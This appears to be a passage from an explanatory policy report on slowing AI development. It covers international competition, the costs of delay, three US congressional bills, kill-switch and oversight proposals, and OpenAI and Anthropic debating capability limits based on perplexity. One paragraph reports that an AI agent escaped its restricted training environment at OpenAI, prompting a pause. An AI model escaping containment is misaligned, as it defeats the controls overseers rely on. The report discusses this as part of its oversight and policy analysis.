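A country that adopts these measures may fall behind countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the strongest economies could end up being those where people have the least influence, and that those who resist the pressure to replace people "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Each country might prefer that all of them hold back, but still gain by moving ahead while the others wait.

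How serious this is depends on whether a measure reduces growth or only consumption. If restrictions on AI cut a country's growth from 5% a year to 3%, a rival that started at the same size would be 62% larger after 25 years. But a country that cuts consumption to spend 1% of its output on reserve staff can still grow as fast as its rival. Narrow human requirements and reserve staff are therefore much easier for one country to adopt alone than a general slowdown.

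Costlier measures need an international agreement that rewards countries for joining. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, a treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals between members and non-members. Every United Nations member state eventually joined. Manufacturers' ability to develop substitutes helped, but a country that gives up AI agents may have no comparable replacement.

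An agreement about outsourcing would also be hard to check. Inspectors can find a large data centre by the electricity it uses, but they can't easily tell whether a foreign minister read an agent's advice before signing it. This may be one reason governments and companies have concentrated on limiting how capable AI becomes.

AI companies face the same problem. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped its restricted training environment. The pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI now argues that without shared rules, careful companies will be left behind. That argument suits its commercial interests, but it is also what we would expect from the worked example of the cautious and lean firms.

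### The case against slowing down

Delay could lead to many deaths and large economic losses. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year. If AI eventually led to treatments that prevented a fifth of those deaths, getting those treatments five years later would mean about ten million more cancer deaths. If AI raised world output by a tenth, each year of delay would cost about $11 trillion, at least ten times what it would probably take to end extreme poverty for a year.

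OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI is already speeding up science and helping to find treatments, and that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They also say that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. Rules that slow everyone down might weaken that competition by protecting the companies that are already ahead.

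Enforcement could also do harm. To know how every firm uses its agents, a government would need to watch firms very closely, and it might use what it learned against its opponents. Slowing AI also delays tools that could help voters and regulators regain influence. If only the most careful countries slow down, less careful ones will shape the technology.

This is a strong case against a general slowdown, but a much weaker one against keeping trained grid operators or human judges. Most of the medical benefit comes from what AI can discover, so a country could let research agents, such as those that design cancer drugs, work at full speed while requiring people to stay in charge of police, courts, armies and elections. Limits on capability, however, would hold back the research agents as well.

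People also disagree about how far ahead to look. Someone who counts only the next century would see a five-year delay as losing about 5% of AI's benefits, and would accept it only if it cut the chance of losing them permanently by about five percentage points. Someone who counts the next billion years would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0000005 percentage points. The longer view would justify almost any delay, and nobody can estimate such tiny probabilities. It would also rule out a delay that made permanent loss even slightly more likely, for instance by leaving a dictatorship in the lead.

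### Bills in the US Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

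| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
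| Stage | Summary published 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed substantially since July. The original bill had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and would have set national standards so that rules did not vary from state to state, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The new version leaves stronger state rules in place, and Obernolte has not formally backed it.

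The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws. The act would impose civil penalties on companies that break the rules and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

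Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest bill, mainly because it would let the government limit how fast AI companies' models gain capabilities and require "meaningful human oversight" of their work. The government could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors without people. But most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, which is longer than the steep rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index took.

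A House bill from July would require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. On 7 December, California lawmakers introduced a package that includes emergency shutdown plans, stronger human oversight and a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

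The three bills in Congress regulate companies that develop AI, with few rules for companies that use it. The power to require human oversight of AI research is a partial exception, because it would limit what AI companies may outsource. The furniture maker could still give its whole budget to any agent the government had allowed onto the market.

### Agreed limits on capability

Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable, but a company would have to show enough safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. As Constantin points out, they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies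 kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't.

They suggest perplexity as the yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if there were eight equally likely options. Lower perplexity generally means a more capable model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the measure a week earlier and published the company's own results.

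Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that perplexity has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and write code, so two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in what they can do. Kaplan also thinks that companies could game the measure and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

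This drawback matters for outsourcing because much of a model's usefulness as an agent comes from that second stage. A company could stay below the agreed perplexity and still sell a much better timber-buying agent every year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for laws to pace AI development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's principles, which include giving evaluators the same access as employees and setting a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems keep building better AI systems.

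Slower progress in AI would delay when agents can take over harder jobs and give governments more time to train reserve staff or pass laws about outsourcing. But it would not stop firms from handing more work to the agents they can already buy.
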